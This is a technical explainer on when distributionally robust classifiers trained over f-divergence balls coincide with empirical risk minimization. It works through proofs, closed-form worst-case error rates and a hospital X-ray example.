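# When f-divergence robust classifiers coincide with the empirical risk minimizer

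## Ordinary training, robust training and the shifts a divergence ball allows

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a way to fit a model when the data it will be used on may differ from the training data. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the training examples, while DRO minimizes the loss under the worst probability distribution in a chosen set around the training distribution. A common choice is the set of all distributions within a given f-divergence of the training distribution, where f-divergences are a family of measures of how much two distributions differ. In regression, the resulting model often differs from the ordinary one, but several results published since 2018 show that in classification the two methods can produce the same decision rule.

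### Classification and ordinary training

A classifier takes an input x, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a label y, such as "pneumonia" or "clear". Most classifiers use a function g with adjustable parameters θ to turn the input into a score. When there are two labels, written +1 and −1 by convention, the sign of the score determines the label. When there are more than two, g produces one score per label and the classifier returns the label with the highest score.

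Users care about the misclassification rate, which is the average of the 0-1 loss (1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one). This loss is hard to train on directly because it changes only where the score changes sign, so a small change in θ usually has no effect and gives an optimizer no direction to follow. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard approach, which is to train on a surrogate loss that is easier to minimize and keep the 0-1 loss for testing. A typical surrogate is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·g(x))), which is about 0.13 for a score of 2 on the correct side and about 2.13 for a score of 2 on the wrong side. A surrogate is classification-calibrated if its minimizer over all functions predicts the most probable label at every input. The logistic, hinge and exponential losses all qualify.

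Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is the formal name for ordinary training. Given N examples drawn independently from a training distribution p(x, y), it picks the θ that minimizes the average loss over them. As N grows, the average loss of any fixed classifier approaches its expected loss under p, which is its ordinary risk.

The Bayes classifier predicts the most probable label at each input, and no rule that assigns one label per input has a lower misclassification rate under p. If 70 of every 100 patients with a certain image have pneumonia, it labels that image "pneumonia" and is wrong for the other 30. Whether training can reach this minimum rate depends on the model class. A model is well-specified if its class contains the predictor that would minimize the expected training loss if the class were unrestricted. For the logistic loss, that predictor is the log-odds of the two labels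 given x, so a linear model is well-specified when the log-odds are linear in x and misspecified otherwise.

The case for ERM assumes that future data also come from p. Suppose a hospital group has 100 labelled X-rays, 80 from a city hospital and 20 from a rural clinic with an older scanner. Its classifier, A, mislabels 4 of the city images (5%) and 6 of the rural ones (30%), a training error of 10%. The group then uses A in a region where the mix is reversed, 20% city and 80% rural. If A's error rate on each type of image stays the same, its overall error becomes 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25%. ERM did little to prevent this, because the rural images made up only a fifth of the training average.

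### Measuring a shift with an f-divergence

To say how far the new mix lies from the old one, take any convex function f with f(1) = 0 and compute

D(q‖p) = E_p[ f( q(x, y) / p(x, y) ) ],

the average, under the training distribution p, of f applied to the ratio between the new probability and the old. If q equals p, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. The f-divergence ball of radius δ is the set of all distributions q that reweight p and satisfy D(q‖p) ≤ δ.

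In the hospital example, each city image becomes a quarter as common (0.2/0.8) and each rural image four times as common (0.8/0.2). The divergences for this shift under three standard choices of f are as follows.

| Divergence | f(t) for t ≥ 0 | Value for the reversed mix |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | t log t | 0.83 |
| Pearson chi-square | (t − 1)² | 2.25 |
| CVaR at level α | 0 up to t = 1/α, infinite beyond | 0 if α is at most 0.25, otherwise infinite |

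A radius therefore has no meaning without a specified f, and even divergences with the same name can be defined differently. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) includes a factor of one half in the chi-square divergence, which would give the same shift a divergence of 1.125.

CVaR (conditional value at risk) differs from the other entries in the table because δ has no effect on it. The only constraint is that no example may become more than 1/α times as common as in the training distribution. The worst distribution under that cap concentrates on the fraction α of the data with the highest losses, so CVaR at level α is the average loss over that fraction. Duchi and Namkoong show that the allowed distributions are exactly the subpopulations that make up at least a share α of the training distribution, including those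 nobody has identified.

Chi-square, Kullback-Leibler and CVaR all come from the Cressie-Read family of divergences, in which f grows like t^k. Chi-square is the case k = 2, Kullback-Leibler is the limit as k → 1, and CVaR is the limit as k → ∞. A larger k penalizes large ratios more heavily, so a ball of a given radius contains fewer shifts.

### The adversary as a set of weights

Write r(x, y) for the ratio q(x, y)/p(x, y). The expected loss under q is a sum of q times the loss, which equals a sum of p times r times the loss. Choosing a distribution in the ball is thus the same thing as choosing weights for the training distribution, and the DRO problem becomes

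minimize over θ the maximum over r of E_p[ r(x, y) · ℓ(g(x), y) ],

subject to r ≥ 0, E_p[r] = 1 and E_p[f(r)] ≤ δ. With a finite training set the expectations turn into averages over the N examples, each with its own weight, and the weights average 1. Hu and colleagues describe this as a game between a learner, who picks the classifier, and an adversary, who picks the weights. The adversary is a name for the inner maximization and stands for no actual opponent. They call the value of that maximization the adversarial risk. Worst-case risk is the more common term.

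The weights must average 1, so the maximum puts more weight on examples with high losses. With CVaR, the worst fraction α of the examples gets weight 1/α each and the rest get none. For Cressie-Read divergences with k above 1, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the worst-case risk depends only on losses above a threshold that varies with the model, so DRO over such a ball trains on the tail of the loss.

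These weights can depend on the label as well as the input, so they can change both how often an image appears and the odds of pneumonia given that image. In the 70-to-30 case above, the adversary may raise the share of healthy patients with that image well past 30%. A shift in the inputs alone, called covariate shift, could not do that.

These shifts cannot give probability to an input that has none under the training distribution, because the weight r only multiplies existing probabilities. If X-rays from a portable scanner have zero training probability, no choice of r will produce one, however large δ is. The finite version is more limited still, because the adversary can only reweight the N training images.

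Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show when f alone keeps a divergence ball from including distributions that put mass where p has none. For Kullback-Leibler and Pearson chi-square, f grows faster than any straight line, so such a distribution is at infinite distance from p. For total variation, f(t) = ½|t − 1| grows only linearly, and under the general definition such a distribution can be at finite distance. Hu and colleagues exclude such distributions for every f by requiring q to be zero wherever p is zero, and their results concern balls defined this way. Someone worried about unfamiliar inputs needs a different set, such as a Wasserstein ball, which is based on how far probability mass must move and so allows inputs never seen in training.

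### Two uses of the radius

Kuhn and colleagues trace the idea of optimizing against the worst distribution in a set to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only a few features of the demand distribution. In machine learning, Bagnell's *Robust Supervised Learning* (2005) considered test distributions that differ from the training distribution by a bounded amount, and derived an algorithm that wraps around existing learning methods. *Robust solutions of optimization problems affected by uncertain probabilities* (Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues, 2013) showed how to turn the worst-case problem into one that standard solvers can handle, for a wide range of f-divergences.

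Unlike the hospital group, Ben-Tal and colleagues wanted protection against errors in probabilities estimated from too little data. In the 2011 discussion paper that preceded their article, the ball is a confidence set, and its radius is f″(1)/(2N) times a quantile of the chi-square distribution. In the X-ray example, with 100 images, two sites, Pearson's f and 95% confidence, the radius is about 0.038, and the ball contains every rural share between roughly 12% and 28%. With 10,000 images, the range narrows to between 19.2% and 20.8%. Either range probably contains the true rural share of the training population, but the reversed mix, at 80% rural, is far outside both.

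A radius meant for real change does not shrink as the sample grows, because more X-rays from the old region give no information about how different the new region will be. Hu and colleagues keep δ fixed as N grows and set it to 0.5 for every dataset in their experiments. With Kullback-Leibler, that radius would let the rural share rise from 20% to about 66%. Duchi and Namkoong also distinguish between a radius of ρ/n, for sampling error, and a fixed ρ, for shift. They find that a fixed radius can slow convergence. At k = 2 the excess worst-case risk falls roughly as n^(−1/2), but at k = 1.5, where the ball is larger, it falls only as n^(−1/3).

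As the radius δ goes to zero, the ball shrinks to the training distribution and the robust problem becomes the ordinary one for any loss, so agreement between DRO and ERM is expected in that limit. Agreement at a fixed, possibly large δ needs an explanation.

### What it can mean for DRO and ERM to coincide

The word "coincide" covers three claims of quite different strength, and writers do not always say which they mean.

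Hu and colleagues prove that, for any two classifiers under the 0-1 loss, the one with the lower ordinary risk also has the lower worst-case risk. The exception is when both worst-case risks have reached their ceiling of 1, so the classifiers tie even if their ordinary risks differ. The next section, "Proof for the misclassification rate: both objectives rank classifiers the same way", gives the proof. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie--Read Divergences* (2026) applies this result to finite data and concludes that every ERM solution under the 0-1 loss also solves the robust problem.

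The claim about decisions concerns only the optima. Two scoring functions can differ at every input and still agree on every label, since scores of 0.4 and 3 both yield +1. When the loss is a calibrated surrogate and the model class is unrestricted, some robust optimum makes the same decisions as the Bayes classifier, even though its scores need not match those of the ordinary optimum. "Proof for training losses when the model can represent the truth" contains the argument. In a related result for regression, the optima themselves agree. Duchi and Namkoong consider a well-specified linear model with squared loss and symmetric, single-peaked noise. For any threshold, the true parameter makes errors above that threshold less often than any other parameter does, so it remains optimal when examples are reweighted by the size of their loss.

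The claim about parameters is that ordinary and robust training, as actually run, end at the same θ. Whether this holds depends on the optimizer and the network as well as the two objectives, and the claim applies most naturally to large networks that can fit every training example. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) repeats an observation from earlier work that once a model has zero loss on every example, the average and worst-case losses are both zero, so reweighting the examples has no effect. The section "Theory of training dynamics: reweighting in networks that fit every example" discusses this further.

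The usual practical case, with a limited model and a finite sample, falls between the claims about decisions and parameters. For this case, Hu and colleagues prove the weaker result that the robust solution also solves ERM, but with a different, steeper loss that penalizes large errors more. The robust classifier can therefore still differ from the ERM classifier trained with the original loss. The section "Theory for restricted models and finite samples: robust training as ordinary training with a steeper loss" covers this result.

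### What "too pessimistic" means

Hu and colleagues call the outcome of DRO in classification too pessimistic. The word is strange for a method that gives the same classifier as ordinary training, because a pessimist usually prepares for trouble. The hospital example clarifies what they mean.

The group also has a second classifier, B, that mislabels 8 of the 80 city images and 4 of the 20 rural ones. Its training error is 12%, higher than A's, so ERM selects A. But under the reversed mix, B's error is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20% = 18%, compared with 25% for A, so a group expecting that mix should choose B. A chi-square ball of radius 2.25 is just wide enough to include the reversed mix, and the group might hope that DRO with this ball would select B.

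The adversary can also shift weight between individual images instead of between hospitals. Against A, it can put a weight of 5.5 on each of the ten mislabelled images and 0.5 on each of the ninety others. The weights average 1, the divergence is exactly 2.25, and A's error rises to 55%. Reweighting in the same way against B, with the same divergence, gives an error of about 61%. DRO therefore picks A, as ERM did. The hospital mix for which B was the better choice is still in the ball, but it doesn't affect DRO's choice because it is not the worst case for either classifier.

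A's worst-case distribution makes the patients A misclassifies, at both sites, eleven times as common relative to everyone else. Each classifier faces a different worst case that upweights its own mistakes, so moving mistakes from one site to the other does not help. The learner can lower its worst-case risk only by making fewer mistakes under the training distribution. Hu and colleagues trace the problem to the losses used in classification and to an uncertainty set so flexible that the weights of different examples are not tied together. If all patients at a site had to share the same weight, the worst case within the same radius would have been the reversed site mix, and DRO would have chosen B. They propose assumptions of this kind as a remedy, which "Theory of structured shifts: which assumptions separate the two classifiers" examines.

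Zhai and colleagues also call the result pessimistic, but they mean that no classifier giving a single fixed answer per input can beat ERM on worst-case 0-1 loss. The result can also be read optimistically, since ERM already offers the best available protection, without robust training, if any reweighting within δ really could happen. The dispute is over whether the ball describes a change worth preparing for.

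Duchi and Namkoong would defend the ball's breadth. Their motivating cases are unlabelled minority groups, such as speakers with an accent rare in the training recordings. A user who cannot identify these groups cannot require examples in the same group to share a weight, but a ball that contains every sufficiently large subpopulation includes the unlabelled ones too. However, their guarantee applies to the loss in the objective, which in practice is a continuous surrogate, and lowering the worst-case surrogate loss does not necessarily lower the worst-case error rate.

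## Proof for the misclassification rate: both objectives rank classifiers the same way

In the hospital example, DRO chose classifier A over classifier B for the same reason as ERM: A made fewer mistakes in total. Hu and colleagues prove that this happens for every pair of classifiers, whatever the f-divergence and whatever the radius δ, as long as δ is above zero. Write R(θ) for the ordinary risk of the classifier with parameters θ under the 0-1 loss, and W(θ) for its worst-case risk over the ball. Their Theorem 1 has two parts, which hold for any θ₁ and θ₂:

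- If W(θ₁) < 1, then W(θ₁) < W(θ₂) exactly when R(θ₁) < R(θ₂).
- If W(θ₁) = 1, then R(θ₁) ≤ R(θ₂) implies W(θ₂) = 1.

A worst-case misclassification rate of 1 means that the ball contains a distribution on which the classifier is always wrong. The rate cannot exceed 1, so any classifier that makes at least as many mistakes also has a worst-case rate of 1. A classifier with the lowest misclassification rate therefore always has the lowest worst-case rate. The converse holds only if the lowest worst-case rate is below 1.

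### From one weight per example to two weights

The 0-1 loss is one on examples the classifier gets wrong and zero on examples it gets right. Let p be the classifier's error rate under the training distribution. (In the previous section, p stood for the whole distribution. For the rest of this section, it is a single number.) The worst-case risk is the largest possible average of weight times loss. Correctly classified examples add nothing to this average, whatever their weight, so the worst-case risk equals p times the largest possible average weight on the mistakes.

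For a fixed classifier, the risk depends on the weights only through their average over the mistakes. We can therefore take the worst set of weights and replace every weight on a mistake with the average over all the mistakes, without changing the risk. We do the same for the correct examples. The new weights are still non-negative and still average 1. Their divergence is no larger, because f is convex and the value of a convex function at an average is never more than the average of its values (Jensen's inequality). So there is always a worst-case distribution with one weight, r₁, on all the mistakes and one weight, r₀, on all the correct examples.

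Classifier A shows why the worst case gives every mistake the same weight. At a chi-square radius of 2.25, each of its ten mislabelled images had a worst-case weight of 5.5. Weights of 8 on five of the mistakes and 3 on the other five would also average 5.5, so the error would still be 55%, but the divergence would rise to 2.875, which is outside the ball.

With only two weights left, the condition that they average 1 becomes p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀ = 1. Let q = p·r₁, which is the probability of a mistake after reweighting. Then r₁ = q/p and r₀ = (1 − q)/(1 − p), and the worst-case risk is the largest q between 0 and 1 for which

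d(q‖p) = p·f(q/p) + (1 − p)·f((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ δ.

This d is the f-divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability q and one that lands heads with probability p. The formula depends on the classifier only through its error rate p, so it makes no difference which patients the classifier gets wrong, which hospital they attend or which labels it confuses. Two classifiers with the same error rate therefore have the same worst-case error rate.

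### Why a higher error rate gives a higher worst case

It remains to show that the largest q increases with p. Take two classifiers with error rates p < p′, and let q < 1 be the worst-case rate of the better one. We need to show that the other has a worst-case rate above q.

If p′ is at least q, then the second classifier's worst-case rate is above q. Since δ is positive, the ball contains a distribution that puts more weight on that classifier's mistakes, which raises its worst-case rate above p′.

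Otherwise p′ lies between p and q, and we can write it as a mixture, p′ = (1 − s)·p + s·q, with s = (p′ − p)/(q − p). The coin divergence d is convex in its two arguments jointly whenever f is convex, so

d(q‖p′) ≤ (1 − s)·d(q‖p) + s·d(q‖q) ≤ (1 − s)·δ < δ.

The middle step uses d(q‖q) = 0, since the divergence of a distribution from itself is zero. A classifier with a starting error rate of p′ can therefore reach an error rate of q without using the whole radius, and the remaining radius allows a slightly higher error rate. Hu and colleagues derive the same bound through a longer calculation on the weights.

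For example, suppose we use Pearson's divergence with δ = 0.5, and two classifiers have error rates of 0.10 and 0.20. A divergence of 0.5, the full radius, can raise the better classifier's error rate to 0.312. Raising the other classifier's error rate to 0.312 takes a divergence of only 0.079, well below the inequality's upper bound of 0.264.

The inequality also proves the theorem's claim about the ceiling. If the ball around p reaches q = 1, then d(1‖p′) is also below δ, so the ball around p′ reaches 1 too.

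The published proof has a small gap because it assumes that the worst case either uses up the divergence budget exactly or sets r₀ to zero. With CVaR, both can fail, because the weights can reach their cap of 1/α while the divergence is still zero. The argument above avoids this gap because it needs only d(q‖p) ≤ δ. The weights that take p′ to q are strictly closer to 1 than those that take p to q, so they stay below the cap.

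### Closed forms

For common divergences we can solve the coin problem outright. With Pearson's f(t) = (t − 1)², the two terms of d(q‖p) add up to (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)). Setting this equal to δ gives

q = p + sqrt(δ·p·(1 − p)).

The square root contains the variance of the 0-1 loss, p(1 − p), so the worst-case rate is the average loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation. The formula applies until q reaches 1 at p = 1/(1 + δ). For larger p, the worst-case rate is 1.

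For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the worst-case rate has no closed form. It is the larger of the two values of q that solve q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = δ, which bisection finds in a few steps. It reaches 1 when log(1/p) = δ, that is, at p = exp(−δ). Total variation is the simplest case, because d(q‖p) is q − p, so the worst case adds δ to any error rate above zero.

For CVaR at level α, no weight may exceed 1/α, so a classifier that misclassifies a share p of the data has a worst-case error rate equal to the smaller of 1 and p/α. Zhai and colleagues use this formula in Proposition 1, which covers classifiers that give one fixed label per input. Any such classifier with the lowest average 0-1 loss also has the lowest CVaR of the 0-1 loss, and if the lowest error rate is below α, the two objectives have exactly the same minimizers. Their proof of the second result takes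 CVaR to be p/α for every classifier, which is true only for error rates up to α. The result still holds, because classifiers with higher error rates have a CVaR of 1, while the best classifier's CVaR is below 1.

The table gives the worst-case error rate for three ordinary error rates.

| Ball | Worst-case rate | p = 0.01 | p = 0.10 | p = 0.20 | Reaches 1 at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson, δ = 0.5 | p + sqrt(δp(1 − p)) | 0.080 | 0.312 | 0.483 | p = 0.667 |
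| Kullback-Leibler, δ = 0.5 | larger root of the equation | 0.222 | 0.495 | 0.661 | p = 0.607 |
| Total variation, δ = 0.5 | p + δ | 0.510 | 0.600 | 0.700 | p = 0.500 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | p/α | 0.020 | 0.200 | 0.400 | p = 0.500 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | p/α | 0.100 | 1 | 1 | p = 0.100 |

The worst-case rates vary widely from row to row. A classifier that is wrong 1% of the time has a worst-case rate of 2% under CVaR at α = 0.5 and 51% under total variation. But the order within each row never reverses, and only the last row has a tie.

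Engineers who work on chance constraints use the inverse of the same function. A chance constraint requires the probability of some bad event, such as a reactor overheating, to stay below a chosen level ε. In *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024) ask how rare the event must be under the nominal distribution for its probability to stay below ε under every distribution in the ball. They call the answer the perturbed risk level. It is a property of the ball and holds for every event, including misclassification. In the Pearson row of the table, for example, guaranteeing a worst-case error rate of at most 31.2% requires an ordinary error rate of 10% or less. When the ball consists of all distributions whose likelihood ratio to the nominal one is at most M, the perturbed risk level is ε/M, which is the CVaR formula with M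 = 1/α.

The inversion shows that guaranteeing a small worst-case probability can require a much smaller nominal one. Heinlein and colleagues took 25 normal distributions, found the smallest ball containing all of them for each kind of distance, and asked what nominal probability would guarantee a worst case of 1%. It was 0.49% with the bounded likelihood ratio and 0.03% with a version of the chi-square distance, and they list it as 0 for Kullback-Leibler, Hellinger and total variation. The choice of ball therefore matters a great deal to someone who needs a worst-case error below 1%, even though it doesn't affect which classifier is best.

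### A shorter explanation from the distribution of the loss

A shorter argument shows why the theorem is true, although it proves slightly less. The worst-case risk over an f-divergence ball depends on the classifier only through the distribution of its loss. A 0-1 loss takes only two values, so its mean determines its distribution. The worst-case risk therefore depends only on the mean loss.

Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, builds on this observation and uses "criterion collapse" for cases in which optimizing one criterion automatically optimizes another. The argument runs through a second formula for the worst case, which replaces the search over weights with a search over a single threshold t. For CVaR it is

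the minimum over t of t + E[max(0, L − t)]/α,

where L is the random loss. With a 0-1 loss and t between 0 and 1, the expression is t + p(1 − t)/α. This is a straight line in t, so its lowest point is at one of the ends, where it equals p/α (at t = 0) or 1 (at t = 1). That gives the CVaR row of the table again without any weights.

For Cressie-Read divergences with k above 1, the formula has the same form, with a power of max(0, L − t) in place of the plain excess. In each case the function applied to the loss never decreases as the loss grows, so for any fixed t, more mistakes cannot lower the value. This remains true after minimizing over t. This result is weaker than Theorem 1 because it allows ties. Holland rules out ties for a related family of criteria when the function is strictly increasing, but the CVaR function is flat below the threshold, where ties can occur.

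The same reasoning also applies to criteria outside DRO. The quantile of a 0-1 loss at level β is 0 if the accuracy is at least β and 1 otherwise, so the most accurate classifier always minimizes it. The tilted risk, (1/γ)·log E[exp(γL)] with γ > 0, becomes (1/γ)·log(1 + p·(exp(γ) − 1)), which rises strictly with p. Holland also gives an example where the conclusion fails. The variance of a 0-1 loss is p(1 − p), which is the same for a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time and one that is wrong 90% of the time. Minimizing the variance, or the asymmetric version of it that Holland studies, yields either the classifiers with the fewest mistakes or those with the most, depending on the model class. To guarantee the result, a criterion has to rise with the loss, as worst-case risk over a ball always does.

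Both explanations require a loss that takes only two values. Two classifiers can have the same average logistic loss but very different tails, and a classifier that randomizes its answer has an expected 0-1 loss between 0 and 1 on each input. "Constructed cases in which the robust classifier differs" covers both. The averaging step in the first proof also requires each example to have its own weight, and "Theory of structured shifts: which assumptions separate the two classifiers" covers shifts that break this condition.

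### What the theorem leaves out of its assumptions

Theorem 1 holds for any model class because it compares two classifiers using only their error rates. Either could be a linear model, a deep network or a rule written by a radiologist. Even if the class is badly misspecified, the best classifier in it is best under both criteria. The theorem also holds for any number of labels and for noisy labels, because the proof uses only whether each answer is right. Zhai and colleagues assume that each input has exactly one correct label, but their proof of Proposition 1 never uses this assumption.

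The result also holds on a finite sample of any size. With N examples, p becomes the fraction that the classifier gets wrong, the expectations become averages, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. For example, with only 100 X-rays, the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on them also has the lowest worst-case error over reweightings of those X-rays. The theorem does not establish whether that classifier will also make the fewest mistakes on new patients, which is the ordinary question of generalization.

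### Choosing settings by worst-case error

Few people train on the 0-1 loss directly, so the theorem matters most for comparing trained models. Suppose a team fits a classifier with several regularization strengths and wants to keep the most robust one. Hu and colleagues point out that choosing the model with the lowest worst-case error on held-out data selects the one with the lowest plain error rate. The same is true of choosing between architectures, training losses or stopping times, provided that the team scores every candidate on the same data with the same ball.

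For this reason, Hu and colleagues did not report worst-case 0-1 risk in their experiments, but it can be calculated from the closed forms. On the blood dataset, ERM had an average test error of 22.4% over 50 random splits, and unstructured DRO with a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.5, trained on a surrogate loss, had 26.7%. Applying the formula to these averages gives worst-case rates of about 69% for ERM and 75% for DRO. Although DRO trains for the worst case, its worst-case misclassification rate was necessarily higher because its ordinary error was higher.

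Averaging worst-case error rates across cross-validation folds can rank classifiers differently from accuracy. The theorem applies to the error rate on one set of data, and the worst-case rate is not a linear function of it. For example, with the Pearson ball, δ = 0.5 and two equal folds, a model that errs on 10% of both folds has an average worst-case rate of 31.2%. Another that errs on none of the first fold and 21% of the second has an average worst-case rate of 24.9%, despite making more mistakes overall. This reversal comes from the curvature of the square root, not from robustness. Pooling the held-out predictions from all folds before applying the formula restores the ranking by accuracy.

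Holland trained image classifiers from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, FashionMNIST and SVHN with several criteria, including CVaR, Cressie-Read DRO and tilted risk. Each criterion had ten candidate settings, and for these three, one of the ten was equivalent to ERM. He kept the setting with the best validation accuracy. By Theorem 1, selecting by worst-case validation error would have favoured the same settings. For tilted risk, the selected setting was equivalent to ERM in every trial on every dataset. For Cressie-Read DRO, it was equivalent to ERM in every trial on CIFAR-100 and FashionMNIST, and differed slightly from ERM on average on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

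The average selected setting for CVaR, by contrast, corresponded to an α between about 0.54 and 0.86, where α = 1 is ERM. But test accuracy was nearly the same for all the methods, and the selected settings varied a lot between the five trials, so these departures from ERM may mostly reflect near-ties. Even if they are real, they would mean that training with CVaR on a surrogate loss sometimes improves accuracy a little, not that it protects against a shift.

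### When the worst-case risk reaches its ceiling

The equivalence weakens once the ball is wide enough for the worst-case distribution to put all its weight on mistakes. For classifier A, this happens at a chi-square radius of 9, where each of the ten mislabelled images gets a weight of 10 and the other ninety get zero. At that radius, the worst-case error rate is 1 for A, for B with its twelve mistakes, and for a classifier that mislabels every image. The robust objective therefore can't rank the three, although A still has the lowest empirical risk. The ERM solution is always among the robust solutions, but these now include every classifier in the model class whose error rate is at or above the saturation point, and some of those can be useless.

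The robust risk can reach its maximum of 1 even when the average error rate is low. Zhai and colleagues give the example of a classifier with 90% accuracy, whose CVaR at α = 0.1 is already 1 because its mistakes fill the worst tenth of the data. A classifier with 0% accuracy gets the same score. Hu and colleagues used a moderate radius in their experiments. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence and δ = 0.5, the robust risk reaches 1 at an error rate of 60.7%. The highest average error rate they report for any method with that divergence is 44.2%, so the ranking by accuracy held for all of those methods.

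Whether saturation matters at a given radius depends on the number of labels. With two labels, swapping the answers of a classifier that is wrong more than half the time makes it better, so saturation is a concern only if it sets in at an error rate of 50% or below. That takes a Pearson radius of at least 1, a Kullback-Leibler radius of at least log 2 (about 0.69), or an α of at most 0.5. With ten equally common labels, random guessing is wrong 90% of the time, and a Pearson radius of only 0.11 saturates the worst-case 0-1 risk at that error rate. An untrained ten-class model would therefore start out saturated under most radii that people use, and its first improvements would not lower the worst-case 0-1 risk.

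Holland notes that if every classifier in the class has an error rate above α, the CVaR of the 0-1 loss is 1 for all of them, so all of them minimize it. Label noise can make this true of every possible classifier. If the X-rays are so ambiguous that the Bayes classifier is wrong on 12% of patients, then CVaR at α = 0.1 is 1 for any rule that assigns one label per image, and more data or a larger network cannot lower it.

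## Proof for training losses when the model can represent the truth

Theorem 2 of Hu and colleagues covers the surrogate losses used in training, with stronger assumptions and a weaker conclusion than Theorem 1. It assumes that f is differentiable, that the learner knows the true distribution p, and that the model class contains all measurable functions, which in practice means any function. The surrogate loss must be classification-calibrated and treat the labels alike. With two labels, this means the loss depends only on the product y·g(x). With more than two, it means that permuting the labels and their scores together leaves the loss unchanged. The common losses, including softmax cross-entropy, meet both conditions.

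Any solution of the DRO problem predicts the Bayes label at almost every input with positive probability under its worst-case distribution q*. At least one solution also predicts the Bayes label at almost every input with positive probability under p. ERM makes the Bayes decisions under these assumptions too, so the two methods can produce the same decision rule.

### Moving weight between two labels at one image

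The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a robust solution assigns the label "clear" to the X-ray image for which 70 of every 100 patients have pneumonia.

The proof first treats a robust solution as the best classifier for its own worst-case distribution, q*. Since the loss is calibrated, the solution predicts whichever label is most probable under q*. So "clear" must be the more probable label under q*, although its probability under p is only 0.3. For example, weights of 2 on the clear cases and 0.57 on the pneumonia cases would turn the 30-to-70 split into 60 to 40.

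But the classifier's loss is lower on the label it predicts, since otherwise exchanging the two scores would lower the expected loss under q*. The adversary has therefore put its larger weight on the label with the smaller loss. If it lowers the weight on the clear cases from 2 to 1.3 and raises the weight on the pneumonia cases from 0.57 to 0.87, the image's probability does not change. With the logistic loss and a score of −1, the expected loss at this image rises from 0.71 to 0.92. The image's contribution to the Pearson divergence falls from 0.43 to 0.04, because the two weights are closer together. The new distribution is therefore in the ball and has a higher expected loss, so q* was not the worst case.

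Hu and colleagues use a Taylor expansion of f, and hence its derivative, to show that the divergence does not rise. Jensen's inequality gives the same result for any convex f. The first step of the proof needs more care because it treats the worst-case distribution as unique. If several distributions tie for worst, a robust solution need not be the best classifier for each of them.

### The worst case as a minimum over two numbers

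A different route avoids that difficulty. It starts from the general form of the threshold formula in the previous section, which Duchi and Namkoong credit to Ben-Tal and colleagues and to the optimization theorist Alexander Shapiro:

worst-case risk = the minimum over λ ≥ 0 and η of λδ + η + λ·E[ f*((ℓ − η)/λ) ].

Here ℓ is the loss, the expectation is under p, and f* is the convex conjugate of f, defined as f*(s) = max_{t ≥ 0} [s·t − f(t)].

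The formula comes from putting a price on each constraint. The adversary maximizes E[r·ℓ], subject to E[r] = 1 and E[f(r)] ≤ δ. Charge η for each unit of average weight above 1 and λ for each unit of divergence above δ, and the objective becomes

λδ + η + E[ r·(ℓ − η) − λ·f(r) ].

The adversary can now choose each example's weight separately, and its best choice makes the bracketed term equal to λ·f*((ℓ − η)/λ). For any multipliers λ and η, the result is at least the true worst-case risk, with equality at the best multipliers.

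The function f* is convex, and it never decreases because t cannot be negative. Its slope at any point is the maximizing t, which is the weight the adversary gives to an example with that loss.

The learner now minimizes jointly over models, λ and η, in any order. With λ and η fixed at their optimal values, the learner minimizes the average of φ(ℓ) over models, where φ(u) = λ·f*((u − η)/λ) is a fixed, convex, non-decreasing function. If the class contains all functions, the learner can choose the scores at each image independently.

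An exchange argument then shows that favouring the most probable label is optimal. Suppose the scores favour a label with probability 0.3 over one with probability 0.7. Swapping the two scores moves the smaller transformed loss onto the more probable label, so the average cannot rise. For the 70-to-30 image with the logistic loss and φ(u) = exp(u), a score of −1 gives 0.7 × 3.72 + 0.3 × 1.37 = 3.01, while a score of +1 gives 2.07. The argument allows ties, which turn out to matter, but it needs no derivative of f and no unique worst case.

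### Kullback-Leibler balls and log loss

For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, f*(s) = exp(s − 1), and minimizing over η by hand leaves

λδ + λ·log E[ exp(ℓ/λ) ].

Implementations often use this form. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) divides each training batch into cells and applies the form to the cells' average losses.

Now let the loss be log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability p̂ that the model gives to the observed label. With two labels this is the logistic loss. Then exp(ℓ/λ) is p̂ raised to the power −1/λ, and at each input x the model minimizes the sum over labels y of

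p(y|x) · p̂(y)^(−1/λ),

subject to the fitted probabilities adding up to 1. At the minimum, p(y|x)·p̂(y)^(−1/λ − 1) has the same value for every label. Solving for p̂ gives

p̂(y) proportional to p(y|x)^(λ/(1+λ)).

The exponent lies between 0 and 1, so robust training pulls every probability towards an even split but keeps the labels in the same order of probability. When λ = 1, the exponent is one half. A label with a true probability of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1. The square root of those odds is 3 to 1, so the fitted probability is 0.75.

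The radius and the data determine λ, which is the same for every input. If every image had a 90-to-10 split, the correspondence would be as follows.

| λ | Radius δ | Fitted probability for a true 0.9 | True probability at which the fitted one reaches 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (ERM) | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.84 | 0.864 |
| 1 | 0.092 | 0.75 | 0.941 |
| 1/3 | 0.253 | 0.63 | 0.996 |
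| 0 | 0.511 | 0.50 | never |

The fitted probabilities are also the label probabilities under the worst-case distribution q*. If a robust model gives a label probability 0.75, that label occurs 75% of the time under q* and more often under p. The model is therefore well calibrated for q* and underconfident for p.

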